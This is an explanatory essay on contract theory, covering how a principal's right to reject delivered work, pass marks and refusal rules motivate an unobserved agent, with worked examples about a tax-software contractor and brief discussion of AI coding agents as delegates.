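# Rejection rights and outcome-based incentives in delegating tasks to agents

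## What is a right to reject, and what problem does it solve?

A right to reject is the power to refuse finished work, which leaves whoever did it worse off. Diners use it when they send back a plate, and governments use it when they turn away a shipment of faulty parts. Economists study it as part of contract theory, which examines how the terms of a deal change what people do. It matters most in the common situation where someone delegates a task and cannot see how the work is done but can judge the result.

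The *principal* is the person or firm that hands over the task and receives the result, and the *agent* is whoever carries it out. For most of the theory's history, both were people or companies. An AI system can now do the agent's work, which makes it harder to say who the agent is.

### A contractor out of sight

Suppose a firm with an online shop offers an outside contractor $10,000 for a software module that calculates the sales tax on every order, including awkward cases like partial refunds and deliveries abroad. Careful work, with proper testing of the awkward cases, would cost the contractor $6,000 in programmers' time. A hasty version that handles only ordinary orders would cost $2,000. The contractor works in its own office, and the firm receives only a file.

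If the contractor receives $10,000 whatever the file contains, it keeps $4,000 by working carefully and $8,000 by rushing. *Moral hazard* is this temptation to save effort or cost because the principal can't see what the agent does. The term comes from insurance, and *Popular information* (2016), the Nobel Prize's plain-language background to that year's economics award, uses insurance to show that the problem requires both a conflict of interest and hidden behaviour. Full insurance would do no harm if everybody were equally careful with or without cover. And an insurer who could see every careless act could decline to pay for those and cover all the true accidents. Real insurers face both conditions, so they make customers bear part of each loss.

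Chance makes it harder to judge the agent's effort from the result. In his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes the result as *x* = *e* + ε, where *e* is the agent's effort and ε is everything outside the agent's control, such as market conditions or measurement error. The principal sees only *x*. The firm can't infer a contractor's effort from the module, because a careful contractor can still ship a bug and a hasty one can deliver a working module by luck. Holmström credits James Mirrlees with the first general treatment of this problem, in the 1970s, and notes that it arises in many relationships, such as those between a lawyer and a client, a doctor and a patient, and a chief executive and a board.

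In 1976, Jensen and Meckling gave the standard breakdown of the problem's costs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends money on bonding, meaning guarantees of its own good conduct. The remaining cost is the residual loss, the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones the principal would have made. Some of this loss has nothing to do with temptation. For example, the firm may have written a poor specification, or the contractor may have relied on an outdated tax table that the firm would have spotted at once. A right to reject is mainly a remedy for moral hazard, though it also lets the firm refuse a module that is bad for innocent reasons.

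### Watching the work or judging the result

The firm can respond in two broad ways. It can *monitor* the contractor, for example by putting an engineer in the contractor's office, asking for daily access to the code, or reading the test logs as they come in. Or it can leave the contractor alone and use an *outcome-based incentive*, a reward or loss that depends on the module but not on how the contractor made it.

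*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents and people should delegate tasks to one another, makes the same distinction. It separates checks after the fact, which can be as simple as a yes-or-no flag for success, from continuous tracking of intermediate steps, resources and methods, which costs more and which it describes as essential for long or critical tasks. It calls both "monitoring". The narrower sense is more useful here, so "monitoring" will mean only observing the work while it is under way.

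A buyer can both inspect goods while they are being made and reject them on delivery. US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with standard contract clauses. FAR's *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996) allows the government to inspect goods at any time and place, including during manufacture, and to refuse them on delivery.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defines a contract as a list of payments, one for each outcome that the principal might observe. For example, a brand could pay an influencer by the view, by the sale, or with a fixed share of the profit. A right to reject is the shortest such list, with two entries, the full fee if the result passes and nothing if it fails. Holmström describes the same scheme for cases when luck does not affect the result. The principal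 pays a fixed wage if the result reaches the level that proper effort would produce, and nothing otherwise.

A right to reject is attractive because the firm needs to know only whether the module passes. To pay the contractor a share of the module's value instead, the firm would have to work out what correct tax calculations are worth to the business. Let *w* be the fee, *c* the contractor's cost of working in a given way, and *p* the chance that a module made that way passes. The contractor's expected profit is *pw* − *c*, and if it cares only about money, it picks the way of working that maximizes this. The threat of rejection therefore works only through *p*, and taking more care pays off only if it raises the expected fee, *pw*, by more than it adds to *c*.

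### What a rejection takes away

An agent whose work is rejected most obviously stands to lose the fee. In sales of goods, the law often gives the buyer a right to reject even if the contract doesn't mention one. The New York State Senate's *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery* (2014), part of New York's commercial code, lets a buyer refuse an entire delivery if the goods "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". The buyer may instead keep everything, or keep some units and reject the rest. Exceptions include instalment contracts, and the parties can agree to different terms.

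A buyer often prefers a working module to a refund, in which case the supplier's loss is having to do more work. Under the fixed-price FAR clause, the government may demand correction instead of rejecting the work, and the contractor must make the repair at its own expense. The government may also charge the contractor for the repeat inspection. If the contractor doesn't make the repair promptly, the government may hire someone else and charge the contractor, or terminate the contract for default. A contractor that resubmits the goods must disclose the earlier rejection, which makes it harder to get them accepted just by finding a different inspector.

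An agent can also lose reputation, which affects it more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets that add each finished task to the agent's public record, along with the principal's judgement of its quality, so that a bad record reduces what the agent can earn later. They acknowledge a weakness in this system, since an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy jobs.

Finally, the firm can pay the invoice, tell no one, and never order again. It needs no contract clause to do this. The Nobel Prize background describes Holmström's 1982 model, in which an employee whose current salary doesn't depend on performance works hard anyway because good work now brings higher pay later.

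A right to reject has no effect on an agent that loses nothing when it is used. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) make the same point about dismissal in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. If everybody earns the going wage and nobody is out of work, a worker fired for slacking can immediately get an identical job and so "pays no penalty". A contractor with a long queue of other clients is in much the same position when one shop owner goes elsewhere.

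Under the FAR clauses, this depends on the form of payment. Suppose the firm sends the tax module back and the repair costs $3,000 in programmers' time.

- With a fixed price, the contractor absorbs the $3,000.
- With cost reimbursement, where the buyer repays expenses and adds a fee on top, the buyer covers the $3,000 as well. Under FAR's *Inspection of Supplies-Cost-Reimbursement* (2001), the contractor merely earns no additional fee on the repair. It has to pay for the repair itself only in bad cases, such as fraud by its managers or a careless employee whom the managers had reason to know about.
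- With payment by the hour, FAR has the buyer pay for the repair hours too, at a rate that leaves out the contractor's profit.

The buyer can insist on a correction in each case, but only the fixed price makes the contractor pay for its own mistake. In the other two, the contractor gives up some profit, plus whatever its programmers could have earned on another job. A buyer who wants to use rejection in place of supervision should probably read the payment terms before the inspection terms.

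This problem already arises with AI. Dütting and colleagues observe that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or by the token (a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes). Customers therefore pay even for useless answers that they throw away.

### The checker, the cap on losses and the promise

A *checker* has to decide whether the module is good enough. The checker could be an engineer at the firm, an outside auditor, another AI model, or a set of automatic tests. Suppose the firm runs the module on 200 old orders for which it already knows the right tax.

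The check can accept a bad result or reject a good one. If none of the 200 orders involved a partial refund, a module that mishandles partial refunds will pass. This is a *false acceptance*. If the firm's own records contain an error, a correct module's output won't match them, and the module will fail. This is a *false rejection*, a term that also covers a good result the principal refuses for another reason, such as having run out of money. False acceptances raise the hasty contractor's *p* and false rejections lower the careful one's, so both weaken the incentive.

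A false acceptance is also hard to take back. Under the fixed-price clause, the government's acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud, and mistakes so gross that they amount to fraud. Under the cost-reimbursement clause, goods count as accepted 60 days after delivery even if the government says nothing, unless the contract provides otherwise. The government then normally has another six months to require a correction.

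*Limited liability* means that the agent can lose at most its payment. If the tax module undercharges customers for a year and the firm ends up owing $500,000, a contractor with limited liability loses at most its $10,000 payment. Dütting and colleagues impose this condition by requiring that no payment in their model be negative. They say it reflects the unequal roles of the two sides and rules out trivial, unrealistic solutions, such as an enormous fine for any defect, which few contractors could pay. Actual contracts don't always limit liability this way. A federal buyer who hires a replacement and bills the contractor may well recover more than the original price, and Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a stake before starting work and forfeit it if they lose a dispute.

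That leaves *commitment*, the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to a rule for checking, accepting and paying. In the standard model, the principal first announces the payments, and the agent then decides how to work. The order matters because the firm's interests change once the file arrives. It might be tempted to find fault with a good module and keep the $10,000, or to accept a bad one because the shop opens on Monday. A contractor who expects either has less reason to take care. The firm can commit itself by writing the acceptance tests into the contract, or by placing the fee in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the agreed condition is met. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automated version, in which the result stands unless the principal objects within a set period. To object, the principal must put up its own deposit, which makes a frivolous refusal expensive.

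### Who is the agent when software writes the module?

The contractor might give the job to an AI coding agent, a language-model program that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. The firm may not know. People will say that "the AI" did the work, but that phrase conflates three different things.

The definitions in the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, distinguish an AI system from its provider and its deployer. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A *provider* is a person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. For questions about incentives, it's more convenient to let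 "provider" mean the company that runs the system and collects money for its work. That company is often the developer, but it can also run a model that somebody else built.

In the example, the coding agent is the system, the AI company behind it is the provider, and the contractor is the deployer. If the firm rejects the module, the contractor loses $10,000. The AI company has already charged for its tokens, so it loses nothing unless the contractor has a claim against it or switches to another provider. The system has no money to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that incentive pay, the usual remedy for wayward managers, "has no purchase" on an AI agent, which leaves human review and built-in constraints. That seems right about the software, but it doesn't apply to the AI company or the contractor, which both respond to money.

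Who bears the loss depends on the contracts between them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which A hires B and B hires C. If C's work fails, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B has to seek recourse from C under a separate one. A contractor that bought tokens on terms that included no guarantee of quality will bear the loss itself. It then has good reason to check the coding agent's output before sending it on, so the firm's right to reject can still improve the module even if it has no effect on the agent or its provider.

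If the firm subscribes to the coding agent directly, without the contractor, it is both principal and deployer. It can reject as many modules as it likes, but each rejection wastes its own time and tokens. It can still put pressure on the provider, though more slowly, by cancelling the subscription and telling other shop owners why.

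## How does the threat of rejection make an unobserved agent work?

With only two ways of working and two verdicts, a few lines of algebra show how large the fee must be for the tax contractor to take care over the module. The algebra follows *The Theory of Incentives I*, a graduate textbook by Laffont and Martimort (2001).

Careful work costs the agent *c* and passes the check with probability *p*, while careless work costs nothing and passes with a lower probability *q*. As before, the principal pays the fee *w* only for an accepted result, and the agent's pay can't be negative because of limited liability. For now, the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares about its average earnings and not how much they vary.

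### The fee and the rent

A careful agent expects *pw* − *c* and a careless one expects *qw*. Care is at least as profitable when *pw* − *c* ≥ *qw*, which rearranges to

*w* ≥ *c*/(*p* − *q*).

The denominator is how much care raises the chance of acceptance. If careful and careless work are accepted equally often, no fee is large enough to make the agent take care.

A principal who wants care at the lowest cost pays exactly *c*/(*p* − *q*). The agent collects this with probability *p* and spends *c*, so on average it keeps

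*pc*/(*p* − *q*) − *c* = *qc*/(*p* − *q*).

This is the agent's *rent*, its expected pay above the cost of its effort. It equals *qw*, the amount the agent could expect to earn from careless work. The principal can't see whether the agent is being careful, so careful work must leave the agent with at least that much after the cost of its effort.

If *c* = 10, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4, the fee is 20, the expected pay is 18 and the rent is 8. With a noisier check, where *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, the fee rises to 50, the expected pay to 35 and the rent to 25. The agent does the same work at the same cost in both cases, but the principal expects to pay nearly twice as much in the second because the check is worse at telling careful work from careless work.

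For the tax module, careful work costs the contractor $4,000 more than rushing. If the firm's tests pass 90% of careful modules and 40% of rushed ones, careful work is more profitable at any fee above $8,000. At the actual fee of $10,000, the contractor expects a profit of $3,000 from careful work and $2,000 from rushing. With the noisier tests, it would expect $1,000 from careful work and $3,000 from rushing, so it would rush unless the firm offered more than $20,000. The firm might not notice the rushing for a while, since half of the rushed modules would pass.

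### Deposits and penalties

The rent exists because the agent can't lose more than its fee. If the agent could also pay a penalty, the principal in the first case could pay 12 for an accepted result and charge 8 for a rejected one. The gap between the two is still 20, so care is still worthwhile, but the agent's average pay is now 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10, which equals the cost of its effort. Laffont and Martimort show that the penalty needed to remove the rent always equals the rent, so with the noisier check it would be 25. An agent that can afford only part of the penalty keeps a rent equal to the part it can't pay.

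The principal could also sell the project to the agent for an upfront price and let the agent keep the full value of the result. Either way, the principal loses nothing by not observing the agent's effort. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent. In this simple model, monitoring is worth paying for only if the agent has little money or dislikes risk.

Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that an employer holding a worker's deposit is tempted to allege shirking and keep the money, and that outsiders can't easily tell who is right. An employer is also tempted to withhold an unpaid fee, but an agent that has put up a deposit stands to lose more, so it has more reason to worry about whether the employer is honest.

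When the principal can't avoid paying the rent, it sometimes does better to accept careless work. Suppose careful work raises the expected value of the result by 15 and costs the agent 10, so the two sides together would gain 5. If the principal would have to pay 18 on average to get careful work, it settles for careless work. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues calculated how much total welfare can be lost this way under limited liability, when better results are stronger evidence of effort. In the worst case, the best choice of effort would produce n times the actual welfare, where n is the number of effort levels the agent can choose from. With two levels, up to half of the possible welfare is lost.

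### When watching is cheaper

Suppose that perfect monitoring costs *m* per job. The principal can then pay 10 only when it sees the agent take care, for a total of 10 + *m*. In the first case, rejection costs 18 plus *k*, the cost of checking the result, so it is cheaper than monitoring when *m* exceeds 8 + *k*. With the noisier check, *m* has to exceed 25 + *k*. A principal should pay no more for perfect monitoring than the rent it saves, plus the cost of the check if monitoring makes it unnecessary.

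The table starts from the first case with *m* = 15 and *k* = 2 and changes one thing at a time, except that the last row has both the noisier check and a penalty.

| Situation | Fee if accepted | Expected pay | Rent | Total cost with rejection | Total cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 20 | 18 | 8 | **20** | 25 |
| Care costs 20 | 40 | 36 | 16 | 38 | **35** |
| Monitoring costs 9 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 20 | **19** |
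| Checking the result costs 8 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 26 | **25** |
| Careless work passes only 10% of the time | 12.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 | **13.25** | 25 |
| Noisier check | 50 | 35 | 25 | 37 | **25** |
| Noisier check, agent pays 25 if rejected | 25 | 10 | 0 | **12** | 25 |

The rent grows in proportion to *c*, so rejection gets expensive on jobs where cutting corners saves the agent a lot. The quality of the check usually matters more. The noisier check costs the principal 17 more per job than the first case, enough to pay for a good deal of extra testing.

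The table makes rejection look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of the results the principal rejects. If some of the rejected 10% are good, the principal also loses the use of them. The table makes monitoring look better than it is too, since real monitoring is seldom perfect.

### Why a pass mark works like a statistical test

The rent can also be written as *c*/(*p*/*q* − 1), so the check affects it only through the ratio *p*/*q*. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often some piece of evidence, here a pass, turns up under one hypothesis than under another. The ratio is 2.25 in the first case and 1.4 with the noisier check. The principal is in effect testing the hypothesis that the agent took care, and it pays less rent when a pass is stronger evidence for it. (The probability *q* is not quite a rate of false acceptance, since careless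 work sometimes turns out well and deserves to pass.)

Most checks have more than two possible results, so the principal has to choose where to set the pass mark. Suppose the firm's tests sort modules into three grades.

| | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Careless work | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If the firm accepts anything rated fair or better, the expected payment is 18, as in the first case. If it accepts only excellent modules, *p* falls to 0.5 and *q* to 0.1. The fee rises to 25, but the expected payment drops to 12.5. The firm saves money even though it rejects careful work half the time, because a careless contractor has only a 10% chance of being paid.

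Graded pay costs the firm more here. If the firm pays 10 for a fair module, it needs to pay 22.5 for an excellent one to keep the contractor careful, and its expected payment is 15.25. Paying for fair modules gives the contractor little incentive to be careful, because careless work earns that grade almost as often as careful work does. Laffont and Martimort prove the general result that, with a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio.

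Taken literally, this leads to absurd contracts, such as an enormous prize for a one-in-a-thousand result. The principal's budget rules these out. If the firm can't pay more than 20 for any module, paying 20 only for excellent ones isn't enough incentive. It has to pay 20 for fair ones too, which brings back the lower pass mark.

*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) is the classic treatment of contracts where both sides face such limits. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) restates the result for an agent with two effort levels. If the principal can't pay more than the outcome is worth, and better outcomes are stronger evidence of effort, the best contract is "live-or-die", which pays the agent nothing below a threshold and the entire value of the outcome above it. If the ceiling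 is a fixed budget instead, the same reasoning gives a flat fee above the threshold, which is an ordinary right to reject.

A single pass mark therefore works better than graded pay when both sides are risk-neutral, the agent can't pay penalties and the principal can't pay unlimited prizes. The result also depends on two further conditions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that nobody can tamper with the result. If pay jumps at a threshold, an agent just short of it has an incentive to push the result over by other means, such as borrowing money to inflate a profit figure. If the result is just above the threshold, the principal would gain by destroying a little of the value to bring it below. Innes therefore also considered contracts in which neither side ever receives less when the result improves. The best of these still pays the agent nothing below a threshold, but above it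 the agent keeps only the excess, like a business owner who has to repay a fixed debt first. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) finds that a capped bonus can be better than this debt-like contract, depending on whether incentives do more good when luck is bad or when it is good.

The other condition is that better results are stronger evidence of effort. Laffont and Martimort give an example in which they aren't. Bad, middling and good results are equally likely if the agent makes an effort, but if it doesn't, the result is middling two-thirds of the time, bad one-sixth of the time and good one-sixth of the time. The cheapest contract that motivates effort then pays the same for bad and good results and nothing for middling ones. A research project might look like this if the lazy approach is to repeat something safe. Rejecting failed projects would then discourage the ambitious work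 the principal wanted.

Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, make the link to statistics explicit for machinery that an agent controls. In one example, a power-grid operator can't see how a generator's owner has set its controls. They allow only two levels of payment and show that the best rule for choosing between them is a likelihood-ratio test on the measurements. This is the most powerful test for telling two hypotheses apart, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics. Their agent dislikes risk and, under the optimal contract, has to pay the principal when the test goes against it, so the result applies most directly to agents with money to lose.

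Holmström (1979) mentions a limit of the testing analogy in a footnote to *Moral hazard and observability*. Because the principal set the fee, it knows that a rational agent will have worked carefully, even if the module fails the strict pass mark. It must still reject the module, because a contractor who expected leniency would have rushed, so commitment matters a great deal in the theory.

### Which other evidence should count?

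Suppose the firm can see the contractor's test logs as well as the result, or knows that a tax authority published faulty rates that month. Holmström's main finding in the same paper was a proof that such a signal can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about the contractor's effort that the result doesn't already carry. Even a very noisy signal of this kind helps if it costs nothing to obtain and use.

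His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the machine breaks down, the best contract pays him more when the fault lies in a component he doesn't maintain. Making his pay depend on something irrelevant, like a coin toss, would only add risk.

Holmström assumed a risk-averse agent whose pay could be adjusted up or down after any result. Under a plain right to reject, pay after a rejection is already zero and cannot be cut further. Chaigneau and colleagues show that some informative signals then become worthless. For example, reading the logs gains the firm nothing once it has rejected the module, however damning they are, but can help it tell care from luck if the module has passed.

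Suppose careful contractors leave convincing logs 80% of the time and careless ones 20%, whether or not the module passes the tests. If the firm pays only for modules that pass and come with convincing logs, *p* becomes 0.72 and *q* becomes 0.08, and the rent falls from 8 to 1.25.

A principal whose only sanction is withholding the fee should investigate successes. Holmström notes that a principal can save money by investigating only after bad outcomes, or only at random, and many organizations do look for causes only when something has gone wrong. If a principal who can only withhold the fee also faces a cap on payments, Chaigneau and colleagues find that extra evidence is useful only for results close to the pass mark, where it can change the decision.

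### Agents that dislike risk

A contractor with rent and wages to pay may care a lot about the chance that careful work earns nothing. This can happen through bad luck in the work or through a false rejection, and the contractor will want compensation for both. Laffont and Martimort work out the extra cost for a simple form of risk aversion, with an agent that can pay penalties. It is

*rc*²*p*(1 − *p*)/(2(*p* − *q*)²),

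where *r* measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. With *r* = 0.01, the extra cost is 0.18 in the first case and 2.6 with the noisier check. The amounts are small because this agent is only mildly averse to risk, but the noisier check makes the premium almost 15 times as large, while it only tripled the rent.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when careful work always passes. A careful agent then bears no risk, even if much careless work passes too. So passing careless work mainly raises the rent, while failing careful work raises the risk premium. A higher pass mark therefore lowers the rent but raises the premium. Accepting only excellent modules, for example, cuts the rent from 8 to 2.5 but raises the premium from 0.18 to 0.78. The lower mark may well be better for an agent that is more worried about risk, or for one that can post a deposit and so earns no rent anyway.

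Risk aversion also weakens the case for a single pass mark. The best contract for a risk-averse agent adjusts pay gradually, with bonuses and deductions that depend on how strongly each result indicates care or carelessness. Pass-or-fail terms are still common. Holmström suggests this is partly because sorting a useful extra signal into just two categories already captures some of the gain from using it, and a contract with two categories is easier to run.

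### When the next job is at stake

So far the agent could lose only its fee. Suppose instead that the firm pays for every module on delivery, good or bad, but places its next order with the same contractor only if the current module passes. Let *V* be the value to the contractor of keeping the firm as a client, and suppose that it has no other work to replace that business. Care raises the chance of keeping *V* by *p* − *q*, so the contractor takes care only if *V* is at least *c*/(*p* − *q*), the same threshold as for the fee. The threshold is slightly higher if the contractor discounts the future.

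Putting future jobs at stake can be cheaper for the principal. If the contractor values the next job at 95% of the current one, a payment of about 13 per job is enough with the more accurate check, compared with an expected 18 when only the fee is at stake. With the noisier check, it is about 28 instead of 35. The principal saves because the profit on later jobs gives the contractor a reason to take care on every earlier one.

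It all depends on what the contractor would do without the firm. Shapiro and Stiglitz put this into a formula for employees who lose their jobs if the employer catches them shirking. Apart from any unemployment benefit, the wage has to exceed the cost of effort by

(*c*/*d*)(*a* + *b* + *r*).

Here *d* is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers, *a* is the rate at which unemployed workers find new jobs, *b* is the rate at which jobs end for reasons unrelated to shirking, and *r* is now the interest rate. With *c* = 10 a month, *d* = 0.5, *b* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.005, the premium is 4.5 a month if a dismissed worker needs five months on average to find another job, and 20.5 a month if the average is one month.

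When every employer raises wages to give workers more to lose from dismissal, labour becomes more expensive and firms hire fewer people. In the model, the resulting unemployment keeps workers diligent. An employer can also supervise more and pay less, since a higher *d* reduces the premium.

The model leaves out two things that matter for rejected work. Its employers never dismiss a diligent worker by mistake, but careful contractors sometimes fail the check. Its workers are also identical, so being fired carries no stigma. When other clients learn of a contractor's rejections, the contractor loses business from them too, so the firm can get careful work with a smaller premium.

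The *b* in the formula reflects a weakness of any arrangement that relies on future work. Workers who expect to leave soon have little to lose and, as Shapiro and Stiglitz put it, "might as well cheat on the firm". A contractor who knows the shop is about to close is in the same position. For the contractor's last module, the firm has to go back to withholding the fee.

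## Can refusal steer an agent that chooses what to propose?

An agent often decides which solution to show the principal, as well as how hard to work. Suppose the contractor finds three ways to build the tax module. One relies on the contractor's own software, so only the contractor could maintain it. The firm would prefer either of the others, but it sees only the design the contractor proposes.

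The firm could pay more for the designs it prefers, but many principals can't pay for better proposals. A regulator, for example, can block a merger but can't pay the companies to propose a better one. So we assume the fee is the same for every design and the firm can only accept or refuse. A design's value to the firm means what it's worth minus the fee. If the firm refuses, neither side gets anything.

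### Turning away good proposals

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal that announces in advance which projects it will permit. The agent then picks its favourite among the permitted projects it has found. The principal can verify what the chosen project is like but never learns which other projects were available.

The idea came from merger control. Suppose a company could make either of two mergers. Merger A would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 2, a total gain of 8. Merger B would raise profits by 4 and benefit consumers by 6, a total gain of 10. If the competition authority approves every merger with a positive total gain, the company proposes A. If it approves only mergers that don't harm consumers, the company has to propose B. An authority that cares about the total can therefore do better by applying a stricter test than its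 own goal implies. But when A is the only possible merger, the stricter test blocks it and the gain of 8 is lost.

An earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), works out the best rule. Let *u* be a project's value to the agent and *v* its value to the principal. The principal should permit a project only if *v* is at least some minimum *r*(*u*). When the principal doesn't care about the agent's interests, this minimum rises with *u*, so the projects that the agent likes most face the strictest test. In one example, *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, *v* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the number of available projects is random with average μ (a Poisson distribution). The best rule is then

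*r*(*u*) = μ*u*/(4 + μ*u*).

With four projects on average, the principal should refuse the agent's ideal kind of project (*u* = 1) unless it is worth at least 0.5 to the principal. With 50 projects, the minimum is 0.93.

A principal that accepts any project worth more than zero to it benefits from raising that minimum slightly, even though this means refusing some good projects. It loses very little, because the refused projects are worth almost nothing to it, and sometimes the agent can fall back on another permitted project that is worth clearly more than zero on average. The gain is larger at high *u*, where more of the agent's other projects could serve as the fallback.

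The principal should be more lenient if it cares about the agent's interests, or if the projects the agent likes tend to be good for the principal too. It may also have to be more lenient when the agent must work to find projects, because an agent that expects to be refused searches less. In that case, Armstrong and Vickers find that the best rule may permit some projects that leave the principal worse off. They also mention an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which restricting people's choices could demotivate them, an effect their model leaves out.

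### How much can a simple pass mark guarantee?

The formula for *r*(*u*) requires the principal to know a lot, including how much the agent likes each project. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, study how well a principal can do with a cruder rule. The principal announces an *eligible set* of solutions, the agent proposes one solution, and the principal accepts it if and only if it is in the set. The simplest eligible set contains every solution whose value to the principal is at least a pass mark *t*.

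Suppose the agent examines *n* solutions, drawn independently from the same distribution. Let *v*\* be the best solution's value to the principal, which is what the principal would get by doing the same search itself. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some pass mark gives the principal, on average, at least half the average of *v*\*, however badly the agent's preferences conflict with the principal's.

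The guarantee improves to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, if a solution's value to the agent is independent of its value to the principal and both values vary continuously. If the principal can also see how much the agent likes the proposal, it can adjust the pass mark to match, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as *n* grows. No eligible set can guarantee a larger share under the same assumptions.

The result requires that no solution has negative value for either side. It also requires the principal to recognize what a proposal is worth, stick to its rule, and know both *n* and the distribution of its own values. The agent must examine all *n* solutions whatever the pass mark is. The principal doesn't need to know anything about the agent's preferences for the basic guarantee to hold, so Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing how much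 it likes its proposal.

The proof uses a result about gambling called a prophet inequality. A gambler who can keep one of *n* prizes sees them one at a time and must take or give up each before seeing the next. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. In 1984, Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that the gambler can average at least half as much as the prophet by taking the first prize above a fixed threshold. The proof applies this to delegation by ordering the agent's solutions from its favourite to its least favourite. The agent proposes the first one that passes, just as the gambler takes the first prize above the threshold.

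The guarantee of one half has a short proof. If *t* is the median of *v*\* and we ignore ties, the probability that at least one solution passes is exactly one half.

1. Whenever a solution passes, the principal gets at least *t*. This contributes *t*/2 on average.
2. The principal also gets the amount by which the proposed solution exceeds *t*. Take any one solution. The others all fail at least half the time, and the agent then has to propose this one if it passes. So the principal collects, on average, at least half of each solution's expected excess over *t*.
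3. Together, these come to at least half of *t* plus all the expected excesses. The best solution can't be worth more than *t* plus all the excesses, so the principal gets at least half the average value of *v*\*.

For the tax module, suppose the contractor examines three designs, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the firm. If the firm could examine the designs itself, it would get 75 on average. The table shows the firm's average when the contractor chooses. The contractor's preferences are unrelated to the firm's in the middle column and directly opposed in the last, so there the contractor always proposes the worst design that passes.

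| Pass mark | Unrelated preferences | Opposed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 66 | 61 |
| 79 (the median of *v*\*) | 45 | 44 |
| 90 | 26 | 26 |

A pass mark of 50 gets the firm most of the way to 75, even when the contractor's preferences are the opposite of the firm's. Setting the mark at the median does worse because the median is meant to give a guarantee for any distribution, and a firm that knows its values are evenly spread can choose a better mark. A mark of 90 is much too strict, since 73% of the time nothing passes.

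The firm loses more under other distributions. Suppose every search turns up ordinary designs worth 1, and one search in a hundred also turns up a design worth 100 that the contractor likes less. If the firm searched for itself, it would average 1.99. If it accepts ordinary designs, the contractor always proposes one and the firm gets 1. If it accepts only the design worth 100, it gets one in a hundred searches, which also averages 1. Either way, the firm gets about half of what it would get by searching for itself.

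Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider an agent that must pay to learn whether each option is feasible. Both sides know each option's value, its probability of being feasible and the cost of investigating it. The principal scores an option by dividing the cost by the probability and subtracting the result from the value. A design worth 60 that costs 5 to investigate and has a 50% chance of being feasible scores 50. Accepting only feasible options with a high enough score again guarantees half of what the principal could achieve by searching, after subtracting investigation costs.

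### Refusing some of the time

Guo and Shmaya's *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) considers a principal that does not know which projects are likely to be available. The principal tries to limit its worst-case *regret*, the gap between the value of the best available project and the average value of what it gets.

The principal has bargaining power only because it can reject everything the agent proposes. If it had to accept one of the proposals, the agent would propose only its favourite project and always get it.

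Suppose values run from 0 to 1. Design A is worth 1 to the contractor and 0.5 to the firm, while design B is worth 0.5 to the contractor and 1 to the firm. The firm doesn't know whether the contractor has both designs or only A. If the firm always accepts A, a contractor with both will hide B, and the firm's regret is 0.5. If the firm always refuses A, its regret is also 0.5 when the contractor has only A.

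The firm does better by accepting A half the time. The contractor then expects 0.5 from proposing either design, so it has no reason to hide B. The firm's regret is zero when both designs exist and 0.25 when only A does.

Suppose the firm knows only that every design is worth at least 0.5 to the contractor. The general rule is to accept any design worth at least two-thirds to the firm, and to accept any other with probability 0.5/*u*, where *u* is the design's value to the contractor. The contractor then expects exactly 0.5 from any design below the cut-off, and the theory assumes that it proposes the one that is best for the firm. The firm's worst-case regret is one-third, compared with one-half under the best rule that doesn't use chance. The cut-off balances two risks. The firm may accept a design worth two-thirds when the contractor is hiding one worth 1, or it may refuse, half the time,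 the only available design, which could be worth almost two-thirds. The expected loss is at most one-third in each case.

If the contractor can propose only one design, random refusal doesn't help when the firm's favourite might be worth nothing to the contractor, who would hide it for any chance of getting something else accepted. Letting the contractor propose two designs solves this problem. Suppose design C is worth 1 to the firm and nothing to the contractor. If the contractor proposes only A, the firm accepts it half the time. If the contractor proposes both A and C, the firm tosses a coin to choose between them. The contractor expects 0.5 either way, so it loses nothing by showing C. The firm now gets C instead of nothing whenever it doesn't choose A. Its regret is 0.25 whether or not C exists, half of what it was. Guo and Shmaya show that allowing three or more proposals doesn't reduce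 the worst-case regret any further.

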